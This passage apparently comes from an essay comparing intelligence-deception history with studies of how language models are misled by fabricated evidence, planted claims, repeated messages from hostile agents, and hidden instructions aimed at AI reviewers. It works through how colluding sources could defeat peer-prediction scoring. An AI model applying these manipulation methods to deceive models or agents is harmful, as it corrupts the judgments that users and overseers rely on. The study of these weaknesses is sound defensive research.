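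Some models could trace a claim correctly and still fail to use what they found. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the sources, it recognised 97 of the 100 weak cases. But when it summarised the pages and then answered from the summary alone, it called 76 of the 100 claims established. Attaching its own verdict on the sources to the summary cut this to three. The American agencies had a similar problem before the Iraq war, when the warning about a known fabricator did not stay with his report.

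Even with a complete map of the citations, GPT-4o-mini accepted 22 of 30 weak claims. It accepted none when the prompt stated the conclusion to draw from the map. But stating a conclusion can mislead models if the conclusion is wrong. When Jiao and colleagues passed on wrong verdicts from a weaker model, four answering models accepted 159 of 164 unsupported claims.

Every page in these tests showed its citations. Jiao and colleagues did not test pages without citations, though a deceiver planting the same story in several places would leave them out.

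### Lies that a model already finds plausible

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested how a model responds when it already has some idea of the answer and an outside source proposes another. For example, a calculator might report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the right answer is 127. In more than ten million trials with twelve models and eight subjects, the models were more likely to adopt an answer they already found plausible. A source that repeated a model's own typical mistakes therefore did more damage than one that made just as many mistakes at random.

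This resembles the way deceivers exploit people's preconceptions under Magruder's principle. The models differ from the analysts whom Heuer described in how much weight they give their earlier beliefs. Let *q* be the probability that a model gives an answer before hearing from the source. In the formula that Kawada and Kellis use, its final probability is proportional to

*q*ʷ × *e*^φ,

where φ measures how strongly the source's message pulls the model towards the answer it proposes, and is zero for every other answer. The exponent *w* is the weight of the model's earlier belief. Bayes' rule requires *w* to be 1. In arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their own earlier beliefs too little weight.

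Suppose a model gives a plausible wrong answer odds of 1 to 4 relative to the right answer, and an implausible one odds of 1 to 100. A source then proposes one of the wrong answers, which multiplies that answer's odds by 20. Under Bayes' rule, the plausible answer would rise to 5 to 1, while the implausible one would reach only 1 to 5. If *w* is 0.4, the odds become about 11 to 1 for the plausible answer and 3 to 1 for the implausible one, so the model would favour whichever wrong answer the source proposed over the right one.

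Heuer's analysts tended to make the opposite mistake of explaining away reports that contradicted their beliefs. If the arithmetic result holds more widely, a deceiver would still do best with a story that a model finds plausible, but would depend less on plausibility than with a human target. True reports should also correct a model's false belief more easily, if they reach it.

Kawada and Kellis also found that models often fail to act on their own judgments about whether an answer is valid. They asked a model whether a proposed answer was valid and, in a separate trial, gave it the same answer while it solved the problem. In puzzles with logical constraints, the models adopted between 93% and 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected. One model rejected every invalid answer when asked to judge it, yet used all of them when solving the puzzles. Even if a model judges a report to be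 false, there is therefore little assurance that it will ignore the report later. Heuer describes a similar failing in people who were still influenced by feedback after it had been discredited.

### Fabricated evidence

A deceiver can also supply documents that make an implausible story seem more believable. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, used GPT-4.1 to turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims and to fabricate evidence for them, such as expert statements and supposed leaks. In their method, called MISBELIEF, the model takes three roles in turn, drafting the evidence, checking it for conflicts with well-known facts, and rewriting it to remove those conflicts. Seven models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5, first without the evidence and then with it.

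The evidence raised the average score by 93%. The percentage exaggerates the change because the scale starts at 1, so a move from 1 to 2 counts as a 100% increase. The changes were still large. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average score rose from 1.94 to 3.91, from disbelief to belief. In a separate test with 800 requests for advice, the evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's suggestions, often replacing a cautious one, such as waiting for confirmation, with a riskier one.

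Some increase in confidence was reasonable for a reader who could not check the fabricated evidence, since human experts found 89.5% of it credible. Wan and colleagues were testing how well a model judges evidence by reading it, which people also find hard.

The quality of the evidence mattered more than the amount. First drafts did little to convince GPT-5 and made it slightly more sceptical of the subtlest claims. A single piece of polished evidence raised its score by 85%, and a full set raised it by about 120%. A deceiver with limited time might therefore do better to improve one document than to add several.

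Wan and colleagues also tried a defence in which a second model described the deceptive intent behind the evidence before the first model read it. This lowered average belief in false claims by 8% to 41%, depending on the models. But a warning attached to true evidence might well lower belief in that too, as the note about shared sources did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Repeated claims among cooperating agents

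Language models increasingly work in groups of agents that divide up a task and send each other messages. A hostile agent in such a group can repeat a false claim until others accept it. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, studied agents that had to schedule meetings while hostile agents falsely claimed that one participant was travelling all week.

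The study took 220 cases in which an agent had already accepted the claim and asked the same agents again, with different messages removed.

| Messages removed | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The message whose removal mattered most | 50% |
| A selected group of messages | 2% |
| A random group of the same size | 41% |

Chidichimo selected the group by measuring how much support for the false claim fell when each message was removed, and how much support the message gave by itself. A repeated claim scores low on the first measure because other copies remain, but high on the second. Withdrawing one of several repeated reports may therefore achieve almost nothing. This could happen when an intelligence service withdraws an informant's report but overlooks other reports based on it.

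The method finds the messages that support a decision, whether or not the messages are true. Chidichimo also tried it on recorded games of *Among Us*, in which players discuss who the hidden impostors are and vote them out. Removing the selected information reduced votes against a real impostor from 92% to 54%. Someone therefore has to know that a conclusion is wrong before using the method to correct it.

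### Can agreement identify the honest sources?

If liars outnumber honest sources, the lie will win a simple majority vote. In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) tried a more discriminating method called peer prediction, which scores sources by how they agree with one another, without anyone needing to know the truth.

To score a source, the program summarises a set of other sources, splits the summary into claims, and records whether each source supports or contradicts each claim. For each pair of sources, it calculates how often their verdicts match on the same claim and subtracts how often they match on different claims, which is the agreement expected by chance. A source that contradicts everything matches the others as often on different claims as on the same claim, so its score is about zero. The program drops low-scoring sources and writes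 a new summary from the rest.

Suppose half the claims are true and two independent sources are each right 80% of the time. The sources agree on 68% of claims, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. On two different claims, their verdicts match half the time. The pair's score is therefore 0.68 − 0.50, or 0.18.

With the sources that Jiang and colleagues gave it, the method correctly answered 72% of questions that people had typed into Google, compared with 39% when the program kept only claims with majority support and 25% for an ordinary summary. The researchers also added four sources that contradicted every claim. A majority rule rewarded the four for agreeing with one another, while peer prediction scored them close to zero.

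The proof that honesty is a source's best policy assumes that sources' errors are independent and that the sources are informative on average. A group with a shared script breaks the first assumption. For example, three liars might share a script that supports half the claims and contradicts the other half, regardless of which are true. Any two liars agree on every claim, so their score with each other is 1 − 0.50, or 0.50. If there are also four honest sources like the pair above, each honest source averages 0.09 across the other six sources and each liar averages about 0.17, so the liars would outrank the honest sources. The four hostile sources in the experiment were easier to catch because they contradicted everything and told no consistent false story.

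The choice of honest sources also helped the method. Jiang and colleagues made their four reliable documents by rewording the same correct reference answer, so the documents agreed because they had one origin. If that answer had been wrong, the method would presumably still have favoured them.

Other methods account for correlated errors. *Beyond Majority Voting*, for example, proposes two ways to combine answers from several language models when some models are better than others and their errors are correlated. These methods may work well when the correlation is accidental, but an adversary who writes all the answers can choose how often they disagree.

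### What computation can add

Computers are clearly better than people at tracing copies. Software can find the likely matches among 200,000 news articles without reading all of the about 20 billion possible pairs in full. It could also keep a permanent record of every source's origin and past mistakes, which might have shown Israeli officers how old Hamas's invasion plan was. But GPT-4o's summaries show that the record has to stay attached to the report at every step.

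Reading each report more closely on its own is less promising. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, asked four models to decide whether 700 statements were truthful or deceptive, using material such as hotel reviews, courtroom testimony and interviews about cheating. The models were right 54.6% of the time, about as often as people usually are. When they were also given relevant passages from research on deception, their accuracy was almost unchanged, at 54.5%. The passages did affect how often the models judged statements truthful, which was 32% of the time with material from one theory and 88% with material from another.

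Using several models to check each other helps only if they make different mistakes. Shao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. If they all rate the same lie as plausible, their agreement adds little evidence that it is true.

More computation also cannot give a model a channel that the adversary doesn't control. Opus 5.5 weighed its six reports almost perfectly because the experimenters truthfully told it where the reports came from. If an adversary had written that description, the same calculation could have led Opus to whatever conclusion the adversary wanted. A model that allowed for this possibility would have the same limit on its confidence as the intelligence staff with five agreeing reports.

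All of these tests were easier than a contest with a live opponent in some ways and harder in others. The experimenters mostly wrote the deceptive texts in advance, so the liars could not watch how a model reacted and repair a weak story, as the British could through Ultra. The liars also did not spend months sending true reports to gain a model's trust, as Garbo did with the Germans. Outside the laboratory, people have already adapted their texts to AI readers. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 report that scientists had hidden instructions in their papers to influence AI reviewers. But most of the models could only judge the texts in front of them, while a real analyst can question a source, order a photograph or set a trap like the one at Midway.
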